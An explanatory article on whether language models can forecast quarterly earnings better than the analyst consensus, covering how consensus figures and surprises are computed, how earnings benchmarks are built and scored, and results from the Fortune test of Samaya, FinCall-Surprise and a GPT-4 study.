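# Can language models forecast company earnings better than Wall Street analysts?

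## How company earnings are forecast

Roberts (2026) reported in the Fortune article *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* that, for 40 of 50 large companies, the AI startup Samaya forecast quarterly results more accurately than the average forecast of Wall Street analysts.

Companies whose shares trade on a US exchange publish their results every quarter, and investors, banks and journalists try to predict them. They focus mainly on revenue, which is the money a company takes in from sales, and earnings per share (EPS), which is its profit for the period divided by its number of shares. A company with 300 million shares and a profit of $900 million has an EPS of $3. The results matter because a share is a claim on future profits, and quarterly results are the most regular hard evidence outsiders get about those profits.

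Most published forecasts come from sell-side analysts, who work at banks and brokers and write research for those firms' clients. The clients, known as the buy-side, are investors such as mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds. Many of them employ analysts too, but usually keep their forecasts private so that they can trade on them before others do. Data firms therefore collect the sell-side forecasts and publish their mean or median, called the consensus. This is the figure newspapers report as Wall Street's expectation, although what investors really expect can differ (traders call an unofficial figure like this a whisper number).

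### One company through a quarter

United Parcel Service (UPS) was among Fortune's 50 companies. Its third quarter of 2026 ran from July through September, and it published the results on October 27.

Well before that, in July, UPS had told investors to expect an adjusted profit of about $7.22 a share for 2026, on revenue of $91.2 billion, according to the Reuters story *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat*, published by KSL. A company's public forecast of its own results is called guidance. Many companies give none for individual quarters. Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, a weekly report from the data firm FactSet, counted 111 companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms that had issued EPS guidance for the second quarter of 2026, and 265 that had issued it for the year.

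UPS's July figure was for the full year, so analysts had to work out how much of it belonged to the third quarter. An analyst normally does this with a spreadsheet model of the business. For UPS, the main lines are the number of parcels, revenue per parcel, and the cost of wages, aircraft, fuel and buildings. Subtracting costs, interest and tax from revenue and dividing by the number of shares gives EPS. The year 2026 was hard to model because UPS was giving up millions of low-margin deliveries for Amazon, its largest customer, while closing buildings and cutting jobs. Analysts had to judge how fast revenue would fall and how fast costs would follow.

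Analysts revise their forecasts until the company reports. The day before UPS reported, EconoTimes' *UPS and FedEx Enter Reporting Week With Lower Earnings Estimates* (2026) noted that analysts had raised their revenue forecasts for the company and lowered their EPS forecasts. EPS forecasts usually fall during a quarter. Butters adds up the median forecasts for all the companies in the S&P 500, and that total has fallen by an average of 4.2% per quarter over the past 20 years and 2.0% over the past five. In the second quarter of 2026 it rose 3.4%, the largest increase since 2021, with by far the biggest rise in the energy sector. Revisions for a single company can be much larger. Between the end of March and the start of July, the mean forecast for the oil company Chevron's second-quarter EPS rose from $2.59 to $5.09. The forecast for the drugmaker Gilead Sciences fell from a profit of $2.10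 to a loss of $7.31, after Gilead issued annual guidance that included $11.5 billion of research and development charges.

By the morning of October 27, the consensus forecast for UPS's third-quarter earnings was $1.63 a share in the Reuters story and $1.62 in the Bloomberg data that Fortune used.

UPS then published two versions of its EPS. The reported figure, $1.37, follows the official US accounting rules (generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP). The adjusted figure, $1.69, leaves out items that the company regards as unusual. Post & Parcel's *UPS Q3 reveals "premium growth and greater network efficiency"* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation of the 32-cent difference. UPS left out $130 million in after-tax restructuring costs and a $182 million write-down of goodwill in its supply-chain business. Goodwill is the premium that a buyer pays for a business over the value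 of its identifiable assets. UPS also left out a $33 million gain on the sale of assets from its MD-11 aircraft, which had partly offset those charges. Each company chooses what to adjust for, but US rules require it to show how it gets from one figure to the other.

The surprise is the actual result minus the consensus. A positive surprise is a beat and a negative one is a miss. Analysts had forecast UPS's adjusted EPS, so the surprise was $1.69 minus $1.63, a beat of six cents, or a little under 4%. Using the reported EPS of $1.37 by mistake would have turned this into a miss of 26 cents. A beat does not imply growth. UPS had earned more in the third quarter of 2025, when its adjusted EPS was $1.74. It had also beaten the consensus by more that quarter, as the consensus was $1.31 according to the Associated Press' *UPS* (2025), a short item that software generated from the data firm Zacks's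 figures.

Six cents a share is a small amount for a company the size of UPS. If net charges of $279 million come to 32 cents a share, UPS has roughly 870 million shares, so six cents a share is about $52 million. The US domestic business took in $14.9 billion in the quarter, with an adjusted operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) of 7.0%. An analyst who forecast a 6.5% margin there and got everything else right would have landed close to the consensus after tax.

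The share price responds at once. UPS shares rose 1.3% before the market opened and were up 6.1% by the middle of the day (Lincoln, 2026, *United Parcel Service (NYSE:UPS) Shares Climb 6.1% Following Earnings Beat*). It is hard to tell how much of that rise came from the six-cent beat, because UPS raised its guidance for the year to $7.28 a share in the same announcement. Analysts had forecast $7.19, which was below even the July guidance. But a beat does not guarantee that shares will rise. The software company Palantir reported revenue of $2.31 billion on November 2, above the analysts' consensus of $2.18 billion. Its shares went up 1.5% and then fell as investors sold AI stocks generally (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*).

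### Why data firms publish different figures

Bloomberg, FactSet, Zacks and LSEG (the London Stock Exchange Group, whose forecast database is still widely called I/B/E/S) each compile a consensus forecast, and their numbers for the same company on the same day can differ. They draw on largely the same forecasts but select and combine them differently. S&P Global, which sells a competing dataset, has published its own rules and explained why vendors disagree, and most of the reasons it gives are mundane.

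One difference between datasets is which analysts contribute. The big banks appear in every major dataset, but coverage of small regional brokers varies. S&P Global prefers institutions to one-person firms and excludes computer-generated forecasts, so under its rules a forecast from a company like Samaya would not enter the consensus. Contributors can also vary between measures for the same company. When Zacks gave its averages for UPS in October 2025, the EPS figure came from ten analysts and the revenue figure from eight.

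S&P Global also drops a forecast after 180 days for companies that report quarterly, and other vendors set shorter or longer limits. Under the 180-day limit alone, a forecast for UPS's third quarter that an analyst wrote in early May and never updated could still have been included when UPS reported in October. But S&P Global separately excludes forecasts that do not reflect the latest guidance or another major event, which would probably have removed this one.

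EPS forecasts can also differ because analysts do not all treat the same items as unusual. In S&P Global's example, eight out of ten analysts include the cost of paying staff in shares and two do not. S&P Global uses only the eight forecasts, but says some competitors mix the two groups. Comparing a forecast with a different version of reported EPS can cause a large error, as an example from Butters shows. The sportswear company Nike reported EPS of $0.72 for the second quarter of 2026 against a forecast of $0.12, but $0.52 of the reported figure came from tariff refunds that Nike expected from the government. Without the refunds, Nike beat the forecast by 8 cents instead of 60.

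Two data firms can summarise the same forecasts differently. If five analysts forecast $1.58, $1.60, $1.62, $1.63 and $1.77 (invented numbers), the mean is $1.64 and the median, the middle value, is $1.62. If the $1.77 forecast is old and the firm excludes it, both drop to about $1.61. FactSet judges whether guidance is positive or negative against the mean, but builds its total for the S&P 500 from medians. LSEG also sells a weighted alternative, the SmartEstimate, which gives more weight to recent forecasts and to analysts with a better record, according to *S&P 500 Earnings Insight* (Dhillon, 2026). LSEG considers a gap of more than 2% between the SmartEstimate and the plain consensus a statistically significant sign of a coming surprise. Dhillon notes that such gaps often close as slower analysts update, but that some last until the announcement.

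A consensus therefore depends on which firm calculates it and when. S&P Global stores a snapshot of its database every two hours and calculates earnings surprises using the forecasts from the day before the report.

The figure recorded for actual earnings can also vary by source. Fortune recorded UPS's adjusted EPS as $1.67, while the company announced $1.69. Samaya's forecast of $1.65 was closer to both figures than Bloomberg's $1.62, so the discrepancy did not change which forecast was more accurate, though two cents could in a closer comparison.

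### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. To get an earnings forecast, a person or another program gives the model documents about the company, such as quarterly and annual filings, transcripts of the calls in which executives answer analysts' questions, recent news and perhaps fuel or steel prices. Some systems instead let the model search for the documents itself. The instructions specify the company, the quarter and the exact measure, for example UPS's adjusted EPS for the third quarter of 2026, and request one number. Current models usually reason in writing before they answer, and may estimate revenue, then margins, then tax and the share count, much as an analyst does in a spreadsheet. The same model may give a slightly different number each time, so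 a forecaster can run it repeatedly and average the results. Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, told Roberts that Samaya worked from public material such as filings, news reports and interview transcripts. Its training material did not include most of the private research on the companies.

A model also draws on what it learned in training, but its training data contain little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 cannot have learned UPS's result for the third quarter of that year, because that quarter had not happened yet. It may well have seen the $1.74 from a year earlier, and if so, asking it to "forecast" that earlier quarter may test its memory. Samaya avoided this problem in the Fortune comparison by delivering each forecast at least a day before the company reported.

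Raghu holds that language models already forecast earnings better than the analysts' consensus, and academic researchers earlier made a similar claim about GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Those who think analysts keep an advantage point to private research and contact with management. Raghu concedes some of this, since Samaya's losses came mostly at very big companies that attract a lot of private research. Critics of the consensus consider it a low bar, and *Why companies' earnings always seem to 'beat' consensus estimates* (Roberts, 2026) gives their main reason, which is that companies nudge analysts toward targets the companies can beat.

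## How an earnings-forecasting benchmark is built and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In an earnings benchmark, each question covers one company in one quarter, and the rule compares the forecast with the figure the company later publishes. Before any model makes a forecast, the builder has to choose which companies to include, exactly which figure to forecast, when to forecast it, what information to allow, and which version of the analyst consensus to compare against. Some of these choices can determine whether the models or the analysts score better.

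### Choosing the companies

Earnings-forecasting benchmarks mostly use large US companies, because their filings and forecasts are easy to get. *FinCall-Surprise* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from more than 4,000 companies worth over $1 billion each. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models' knowledge of finance, includes an earnings task with 50 large companies. Results for companies like these may not hold for small ones, where the analyst consensus can be based on two or three forecasts.

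Li and colleagues excluded a quarter if a one-off item, such as a write-down, moved EPS by at least half the company's usual level (with a minimum of five cents). For a company that normally earns $2 a share, a one-off charge of $1 is enough. This makes sense for comparing models with each other, since no model could have predicted a sudden write-down from old filings. But the rule uses information that nobody had when the forecast was due. Gilead's second quarter of 2026, with its huge research charges, would probably have been excluded, even though the company's shareholders were still exposed to that quarter's results.

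### Choosing the figure

Suppose a model had forecast UPS's reported EPS for the third quarter of 2026 exactly, at $1.37. Analysts were forecasting adjusted EPS, and their consensus was $1.63. A benchmark that scores both against the adjusted result of $1.69 gives the model an error of 32 cents and the consensus an error of 6 cents. Scoring both against the reported result gives the model no error and the consensus an error of 26 cents, so even a model with only a rough idea of UPS's restructuring costs could easily beat the consensus.

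The solution is to use the same definition of earnings for the forecast, the consensus and the result. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* with the I/B/E/S database, which keeps a separate series of analysts' forecasts for reported EPS. Li and colleagues also asked for reported EPS, but their test has no analyst consensus, so it can rank models but cannot show whether any of them beats Wall Street. They also had to correct for share splits. When a company splits each share into ten, a forecast of $5.00 before the split is equivalent to $0.50 after it.

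Revenue is a different forecasting target from EPS, and companies beat the consensus on it less often. Insider Monkey's *9 Stocks With Better-Than-Expected Earnings* cites FactSet figures showing that around 75% of S&P 500 companies beat EPS estimates and around 60% beat revenue estimates.

Some tests measure whether a model can predict if earnings will rise or fall from a year earlier. This is different from predicting whether they will beat the consensus, since earnings can fall and still beat it, as UPS's did. Rising earnings are common, so a model can score high on direction with little forecasting skill. In one of the two periods that Li and colleagues tested, a rule that always predicted growth was right 77% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, was right 88% of the time. In a later period, the rule was right 72% of the time and the model 80%.

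### Fixing the moment and the information

A forecast gets easier as the quarter goes on. Li and colleagues gave the models only information available by the day before the quarter began, so they had to forecast all three months of business. In the Fortune test, Samaya's deadline was the day before each company reported, weeks after the quarter ended. Because of this difference in timing, errors from the two tests are not comparable.

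The analyst consensus has to come from the same moment as the model's forecast. A model that forecast Chevron's second-quarter EPS in July would have an unfair advantage over the March consensus, because it could use the information that had since led analysts to nearly double their estimate. Comparing a March forecast with the July consensus would give the analysts the same advantage.

The builder also decides what the model may read. Li and colleagues gave each model a fixed packet: revenue, net income and EPS for the latest four published quarters, EPS for the same quarter a year earlier, and the company's own commentary and guidance. The models could not use the web. A model that can search works more like an analyst, but in a test on past quarters it may find news articles updated after the results, or databases that show corrected figures instead of the original ones. A model may also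 remember the result from its training, which causes look-ahead bias. Engineer's Codex's *An LLM Benchmark Idea*, a blog post, suggests using every S&P 500 release from 2015 to 2024 with the model's knowledge cutoff set before each release. A tester can choose a model with an early cutoff but can't change the cutoff of an existing one, and few models worth testing have a cutoff before 2015. To avoid look-ahead bias, the post also recommends testing on quarters after the model's cutoff.

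Finally, the builder decides whether the model should answer with a number, a direction (beat or miss) or a probability. The wording of the prompt can also matter a little. Li and colleagues ran every question three times and averaged the scores, then repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the model to do whatever it took to be accurate. Sol's average error fell by 3% to 7%, but the error of GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, rose slightly in the later period.

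### Blind and anchored forecasts

A blind forecast is one that the model makes without seeing the consensus. An anchored forecast starts from the consensus and adjusts it:

forecast = consensus + adjustment

A blind forecast tests whether the model can work out a company's earnings for itself, while an anchored forecast tests whether it can tell which way the analysts are wrong. An anchored forecast can't be much worse than the analysts' estimate as long as the adjustments stay small.

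An anchored forecast wins, meaning it is closer than the consensus to actual earnings, when the adjustment goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the surprise. UPS beat its $1.63 consensus by six cents, so any forecast above $1.63 and below $1.75 would have won. If about 75% of companies beat on EPS, a program that added one cent to every consensus would win roughly 75% of the time without using any information about individual companies. A consensus adjusted by a fixed amount like this is called a "shifted consensus". A model that is given only the consensus and has learned that companies usually beat can do the same.

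Few tests are strictly blind, meaning that the model sees no analyst forecasts. Wang and colleagues compared a "direct" forecast with an anchored one, but their direct prompt also gave the model the analysts' mean, median and spread, and told it to use the consensus as an anchor. In their results, anchoring put more forecasts inside the analysts' range but increased the error against the actual figure. Li and colleagues' forecasts are blind in the sense that the packet held no analyst figures. Blindness is hard to guarantee for a system that reads the news, because articles previewing a company's results normally quote the consensus.

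### Scoring a number

The table below shows three invented companies.

| Company | Actual EPS | Consensus | Model | Consensus error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total | | | | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The errors here are absolute errors, which ignore whether the forecast was too high or too low:

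absolute error = |forecast − actual|

The win rate is the share of companies for which the model's error is smaller than the consensus's. The model wins at A and B and loses at C, so its win rate is two out of three, or 67%. Fortune's headline figure for Samaya, 40 out of 50, is a win rate of 80%. The measure is easy to understand, and a single extreme result can't distort it much. But a win by a tenth of a cent counts as much as a loss by a dollar.

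The error ratio takes size into account:

error ratio = total model error ÷ total consensus error

In the example the ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.15, or 2.8. A ratio below 1 would mean that the model was more accurate overall, so on this measure the model did almost three times as badly as the consensus, even though it won two companies out of three. An investor who makes many small, equal bets on which side of the consensus the result will land may care more about the win rate, while one who could lose heavily on company C will care about the ratio. A benchmark report should give both scores, and readers have reason to be suspicious of one that gives only the win rate.

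Totals like this have their own problem, which is that companies with high EPS dominate them. A 20-cent error is tiny for a company that earns $15 a share and huge for one that earns 30 cents. Dividing by actual EPS seems the obvious fix. At company C the model is 80% off and the consensus 20% off. But the percentage becomes enormous as EPS gets close to zero, and it is meaningless at zero. So researchers often divide by the share price instead, which is always positive:

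scaled error = |forecast − actual| ÷ share price

Suppose A's shares cost $50, B's $80 and C's $400. C's 40-cent error is then only 0.1% of its share price, and the error ratio falls from 2.8 to about 1.3. The model still loses, but by much less, because the scaled score gives little weight to errors at a company whose shares are expensive relative to its profits.

Li and colleagues used this score, with the share price from just before the information cutoff. Sol's average error was 0.14% of the share price, or 14 cents on a $100 share, for results published between May and October 2025, and 0.30% for results published between July and October 2026. The later quarters were harder to predict. A naive rule that repeated EPS from the same quarter a year earlier also got worse, going from 0.27% to 0.45%, and so did an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, going from 0.19% to 0.36%. An error figure therefore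 means little unless it is compared with other forecasts for the same companies and quarters.

They also counted hits, meaning forecasts within five cents or 10% of the actual figure, whichever is larger. By this rule, the model and the consensus tie in the invented example, because each hits at A and B and misses at C. The same six forecasts therefore favor the model under one scoring rule, the consensus under another, and neither under the third.

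### Ranking a model among analysts

A benchmark can also compare the model with individual analysts. Wang and colleagues checked how often the model's error was smaller than that of the median analyst, the analyst a quarter of the way down the accuracy ranking, and the best analyst for that company and quarter. The best analyst is very hard to beat because nobody knows who it will be until the result is out.

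The median analyst is usually easier to beat than the consensus, so "better than a typical analyst" is a weaker claim than "better than the consensus". Individual errors partly cancel when the data firm averages the forecasts, and the consensus error can never be larger than the average size of the individual errors.

Wang and colleagues also report an "analyst-equivalent percentile", which is easy to misread:

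percentile = 100 × (number of analysts whose forecast is at or below the model's) ÷ (number of analysts)

The model's percentile rank among analysts' forecasts measures how optimistic it is, not how accurate it is. Suppose five analysts forecast earnings per share (EPS) of 0.52, 0.55, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.70 for company C, for a consensus of 0.60. If the model forecasts 0.90, it ranks at the 100th percentile. If actual EPS is 0.50, its forecast is also the least accurate of the six.

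### Scoring a beat or a miss

If the answer is a probability that the company will beat, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the average over all companies of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a beat and 0 for a miss. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A and B beat the consensus in the example and C missed. If the model had given probabilities of 80%, 70% and 90%, the squares would be 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and the score 0.31. Always answering 75% would have given 0.23.

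A model's Brier score should be compared with that of a forecaster who knows only the beat rate. If 75% of companies beat on EPS and the forecaster always answers 75%, its expected score is 0.19. For revenue, where about 60% beat, the equivalent score is 0.24. A model that scores 0.19 has therefore shown no skill on EPS but some skill on revenue.

When the answer is one word or letter, a model may also favor one option for reasons unrelated to the company. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026) describes a check in which researchers tell the model to answer A if earnings beat expectations and B if they missed, then swap the letters and ask again.

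### FinCall-Surprise

The largest problem with beat-or-miss tests is that most companies beat the consensus, and FinCall-Surprise shows that this can make results very misleading. Shu and colleagues collected 2,688 earnings calls between executives and analysts from 2019 to 2021, each with a transcript averaging about 8,600 words, about an hour of full audio, and the slides. The model had to predict from one quarter's call whether the company would beat or miss the consensus in the next quarter, about three months later.

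They calculated the surprise as

(actual EPS − mean forecast) ÷ standard deviation of the forecasts

using forecasts that analysts had issued within a month after the call. Anything of 0.5 or more counted as positive and anything of −0.5 or less as negative. They dropped everything in between, because small surprises tend to move share prices little and may reflect companies managing their earnings. Dividing by the spread of the forecasts means that a one-cent beat can count as large if the analysts nearly all agreed.

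Shu and colleagues tested 26 models: five general text models, four text models with extra training on finance, twelve that could also read images (among them GPT-5 and GPT-4.1), and five that took audio. The image models got three randomly chosen slides along with the transcript, and the audio models got only the recording. About a fifth of the transcripts were too long for the smallest models, so a separate program summarised parts of them, starting with the remarks of the operator who introduces the speakers.

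A program that always answered "positive" would have scored about 85% overall, because 79% of the surprises in the dataset were positive in 2019, 86% in 2020 and 89% in 2021. None of the 26 models matched that score. Fifteen scored above 70%, and the best, an audio version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, reached 84%. The highest accuracy was 78% in 2019, 84% in 2020 and 88% in 2021, each one or two points below what always answering "positive" would have scored that year.

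Shu and colleagues used scores that give beats and misses equal weight. One of them, macro recall, averages the share of beats and the share of misses that a model predicted correctly. A model that always answers "positive" gets all of the beats right and none of the misses, so its macro recall is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Most models scored close to 50%. GPT-5 had one of the worse accuracy figures, at 62%, but the best macro recall, at 58%, which works out to roughly 64% of the beats and a little over half of the misses predicted correctly. Shu and colleagues take this as a sign of sounder reasoning. It is better than chance, but GPT-5's training data covers the years tested, so some of its advantage could come from memory.

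Their suggestion that slides and voices carry extra information is less convincing. Accuracy in the Qwen-2.5 family rose from 80% with text to 82% with slides and 84% with audio, but macro F1, which also weights beats and misses equally, fell from 0.50 to 0.48 to 0.47. Always answering "positive" would score about 0.46, so the simpler explanation is that the audio model answered "positive" more often.

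Two of the finance-trained models scored only 10% and 12%. They leaned toward "negative" and sometimes wrote sentences that made no sense. They also often ignored the required answer format, which Shu and colleagues marked as wrong. These were small models, and all 26 models tested are now old, so the scores don't show what current models can do, though test builders still face the same problem.

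### Recording forecasts before the results exist

In a live test, the forecaster records its forecasts before the companies report, so it cannot have memorised the results. Outsiders still need evidence that the forecasts came first. In the Fortune test, Samaya provided it by giving its forecasts to the journalist, Roberts, in advance.

Wall Street Arena, a website that logs earnings forecasts by AI models, computes a SHA-256 hash of every forecast when the forecast is created, according to its *Forecast Audit Log* (2025). SHA-256 is a public formula that turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one digit of the forecast gives a completely different one. Anyone can later run the formula on the published forecast and check that the strings match.

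A hash proves that the text hasn't changed but not when somebody wrote it. For the date, Wall Street Arena relies on the history of changes in Git, a system programmers use to track versions of files. This is decent but not conclusive evidence, because the person who saves a change in Git can set its date. The evidence is stronger if outsiders have copied the files in the meantime. A hash also can't stop a forecaster from making ten forecasts and later pointing to the best one. Each day's log therefore has a second hash, for the manifest, which should fix the whole list of forecasts.

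The log has 111 forecasts for 17 companies on December 28, 2025, 56 for 14 companies on January 8, 2026, and 87 for 44 companies on February 2. Each entry gives EPS, revenue, a confidence figure, the reasoning and often a full set of projected accounts. The entries don't include the actual result or a score, so readers have to look up the results and score the forecasts themselves to learn whether the models beat the consensus.

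A benchmark has to state in advance which forecast counts, for example the last one before the company reports. On December 28 a Claude Opus model from Anthropic forecast Apple's earnings per share for the quarter ending in December at $2.68, when the consensus was $2.65. By January 8 its forecast was $2.58. The December forecast beats the consensus if Apple earns more than about $2.66, and the January one does if Apple earns less than about $2.61. Someone who could choose between them after Apple reports would therefore beat the consensus in almost every case.

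The Apple entries also illustrate anchoring. The model's list of sources includes the $2.65 consensus. It logged two forecasts that day, each with a headline figure of $2.68 a share and a worksheet that runs from revenue down to profit. One worksheet has a profit of $42.4 billion and 14.92 billion shares, and correctly lists the result as $2.84 a share. The other has a profit of $42.1 billion and the same number of shares, which is $2.82 a share, but lists the result as $2.68. Wall Street Arena would score the $2.68, which did not come from the model's own arithmetic and probably came from staying close to the consensus.

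For the same company, one model can forecast results above the consensus and another below it. In the February log, DeepSeek-V3.2 and xAI's Grok-4.1 both forecast the fourth-quarter results of Adaptimmune, a small biotech company, for which the consensus was a loss of 17 cents a share on revenue of $20 million. DeepSeek forecast a loss of 18.5 cents on revenue of $1 million, because the company had little prepaid income left to book. Grok forecast a loss of 7 cents on $28 million, because it expected the $28.9 million customers owed the company to turn into revenue. That looks like a mistake, as money owed by customers is normally revenue a company has already booked. Both models gave their confidence as 85%. It is unclear from the log whether this is the probability of a beat, a miss or a result within some distance of the forecast, so a Brier score can't be calculated from it.

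Other live contests are less relevant to the question. TickerLeague's *Estimates Leaderboard* is part of a free game where people forecast quarterly revenue and EPS, earning the most points for landing within 3%. Some players on the board have only four finished forecasts. The University of Chicago's Prophet Arena has models forecast general events, such as whether petrol prices will pass a certain level. The university's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a leaderboard that changes as each event happens. A similar board for earnings would fill up more slowly than models change, since each company reports only four times a year. DeepSeek had moved on to version 4.1 by October 2026, eight months after its older model made the Adaptimmune forecast.

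## The case that language models already beat the consensus

The best evidence for this view comes from a live test in which a journalist, Roberts, had every forecast before each company reported its earnings. In October 2026 Samaya, which sells AI research tools to clients including banks and hedge funds, told Roberts that it could predict earnings more accurately than analysts, and Roberts asked for proof. Samaya had raised $43 million the year before.

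### The Fortune test

Fortune and Samaya chose 50 big companies from ten sectors, including health care, energy and IT. They ranged from Coca-Cola to the used-car seller Carvana, and all reported third-quarter results between October 26 and November 5. Samaya forecast either EPS or revenue for each company, whichever mattered more for that company, and delivered the forecast at least a day before the results. Roberts put the forecasts in a spreadsheet beside Bloomberg's consensus and added the actual figures as they came out.

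Samaya was closer than the analysts for 40 of the 50 companies, usually by a considerable margin, according to Roberts. If the two were equally accurate, a result this lopsided would almost never happen by chance. However, all 50 results come from one quarter, and Roberts calls the sample small.

Roberts published the numbers for five companies. Revenue is in billions of dollars and EPS in dollars.

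| Company and figure | Actual | Samaya | Consensus | Samaya's error | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | 34.31 | 34.52 | 34.77 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| UPS, adjusted EPS | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Palantir, revenue | 2.31 | 2.30 | 2.18 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Permian Resources, EPS | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.065 |
| Yum Brands, EPS | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

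At these five companies, Samaya missed the actual figure by 2.2% on average, and the consensus missed it by 4.8%. Roberts picked them as notable wins and the most notable loss, so the averages may not hold for the other 45. Samaya beat the consensus in two of the three EPS cases, but its errors across the three total 16 cents, close to the consensus total of 18.5 cents, because it was 14 cents off at Yum Brands.

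The gaps between Samaya's forecasts and the consensus are more informative than its wins. At Verizon, Samaya forecast $250 million less revenue than the analysts did, and the result was $460 million below the analysts' forecast. At UPS, Samaya was 3 cents above the consensus and the result was 5 cents above. At Palantir, Samaya was $120 million above and the result was $130 million above. At Permian Resources, an oil and gas producer, Samaya was 6.5 cents above, which was exactly right. In all four cases, Samaya departed from the consensus in the right direction and went at least half of the way to the result. Its adjustments were largest, in percentage terms, where the analysts were furthest off.

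Raising every consensus estimate by the same percentage could not have produced these four wins. That method wins often when most companies beat, and Dhillon found that 85% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported by August 6, 2026 beat on EPS. But it would have lost at Verizon, and no single percentage would have landed so near the result at both UPS and Permian Resources. The full spreadsheet would show whether the other 36 wins are similar. If they are, Samaya's forecasts contained information about individual companies that the consensus had missed. If most of them were small increases over the consensus at companies that went on to beat, the forecasts may have contained very little such information.

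Samaya's model probably had access to the analysts' consensus, because its material included news reports. Proponents can accept this, since an investor who already has the consensus only wants to know whether the model can improve on it.

### Where Samaya lost

Samaya adjusted in the wrong direction at Yum Brands, forecasting 7 cents less than the analysts when the company earned 7 cents more. Amazon and Google both reported less revenue than analysts had expected, and Samaya's forecasts were further off than the analysts'. For each company, Samaya must have forecast either more revenue than the analysts did or a shortfall more than twice as large as the real one.

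Raghu's explanation is that the consensus typically won at very big companies with a lot of private research. That fits Amazon and Google well, but it's less obvious that it fits S&P Global, PayPal or Yum Brands. Samaya also beat the consensus at Verizon, even though plenty of analysts follow it.

Raghu said Samaya would probably add analysts' notes to the training data for future earnings forecasts. She also worried that the notes could teach the model to stay near the consensus, as analysts like to do. If she is right about both, private research would improve Samaya's forecasts for the largest companies and might worsen them for others.

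### GPT-4 and next year's earnings

Two years earlier, *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2024) had reported that a much weaker model, GPT-4, beat analysts at predicting whether a company's earnings would rise or fall the following year. GPT-4 based its predictions on the company's accounts. The paper was widely cited as evidence that language models could do an analyst's job.

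The figures here come from the November 2024 draft. Nikolaev withdrew a newer version from the preprint server in February 2025. The European finance forum SUERF also temporarily withdrew its policy brief on the same work by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, for revision at the author's request. It is unclear what needed changing. The results are unfinished work and deserve less weight than their fame suggests, though the withdrawals don't show that they are wrong.

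Kim and colleagues used 150,678 sets of annual accounts from Compustat, a database of company accounts, covering 15,401 US-listed companies from 1968 to 2021. They rebuilt each set in the same layout, with two years of balance sheets, which list what a company owns and owes, and three years of income statements, which run from revenue down to profit. They removed names and dates so that GPT-4 would have to work from the numbers, though whether this stops a model from recognising a company is disputed. GPT-4 received no news, commentary from executives or information about the industry.

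They tried two prompts. The simple one showed GPT-4 the accounts and asked whether earnings would go up or down. The longer one told it to act as a financial analyst and work in steps:

1. Describe notable changes in the accounts.
2. Choose and calculate financial ratios, such as profit as a share of sales, writing out each formula before putting in the numbers.
3. Explain what the ratios mean for the business.
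4. Predict a rise or a fall, and give reasons.

GPT-4 also had to state whether the change would be large, moderate or small, and how confident it was.

### Turning analysts' forecasts into a direction

Analysts publish an EPS figure, so Kim and colleagues had to convert it into a prediction of "up" or "down". For a company that published its 2018 results in February 2019, they took the median of the 2019 EPS forecasts that analysts issued within a month of publication, requiring at least three forecasts. If the median was higher than the company's adjusted EPS for 2018, they counted it as a prediction that earnings would rise. They then checked the prediction against the actual change in reported EPS from 2018 to 2019.

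The analysts' forecasts were therefore almost a year old when the results came out, whereas analysts in the Fortune test could forecast until shortly before the announcement. Analysts forecasting almost a year ahead have little information beyond the accounts GPT-4 saw and what they know about the industry and the economy. The comparison covered 39,533 company-years from 1983 onward.

| Forecaster | Correct direction |
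|---|---|
| Rule: earnings move the same way as last year | 49.11% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.33% |
| Analysts, within one month of last year's results | 52.71% |
| Analysts, forecasts from months two and three | 55.95% |
| Analysts, forecasts from months four to six | 56.58% |
| Most accurate fifth of analysts, within one month | 56.75% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 60.35% |

Working in steps raised GPT-4's score by eight percentage points and put it ahead of every group of analysts. The analysts' later forecasts were harder to beat, because by then they could have seen one or two quarters of the year they were predicting, while GPT-4 still had only the earlier accounts. Kim and colleagues chose the best fifth of analysts by accuracy in the previous year, so an investor could have identified them in advance.

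The 7.6-point lead over the first-month consensus overstates GPT-4's skill. Earnings rose in 55.5% of all the company-years in the dataset, and Kim and colleagues report a similar frequency in the part with analyst forecasts. A program that always answered "up" would have been right about 55% of the time, compared with 52.71% for the analysts in the first month. GPT-4's lead over that program is about five points, which is still real skill on a noisy question. The analysts' score looks oddly low for people who follow these companies for a living.

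Part of the explanation could be that the forecast's direction is measured from adjusted EPS and the outcome's from reported EPS. Suppose a company had adjusted EPS of $2.00 and reported EPS of $1.50 in 2018 because of a write-down. Analysts forecast $1.90 for 2019, and the company earns exactly $1.90 on both measures. The forecast counts as "down" from $2.00 and the outcome as "up" from $1.50, so a perfect forecast is scored as a mistake. Kim and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the two measures move in the same direction about 90% of the time. Scoring the analysts against adjusted EPS slightly lowered their accuracy. The results were similar after dropping the company-years where the two measures disagreed, about 12% of the total, and after dropping every company where they had ever disagreed, which removed 58%.

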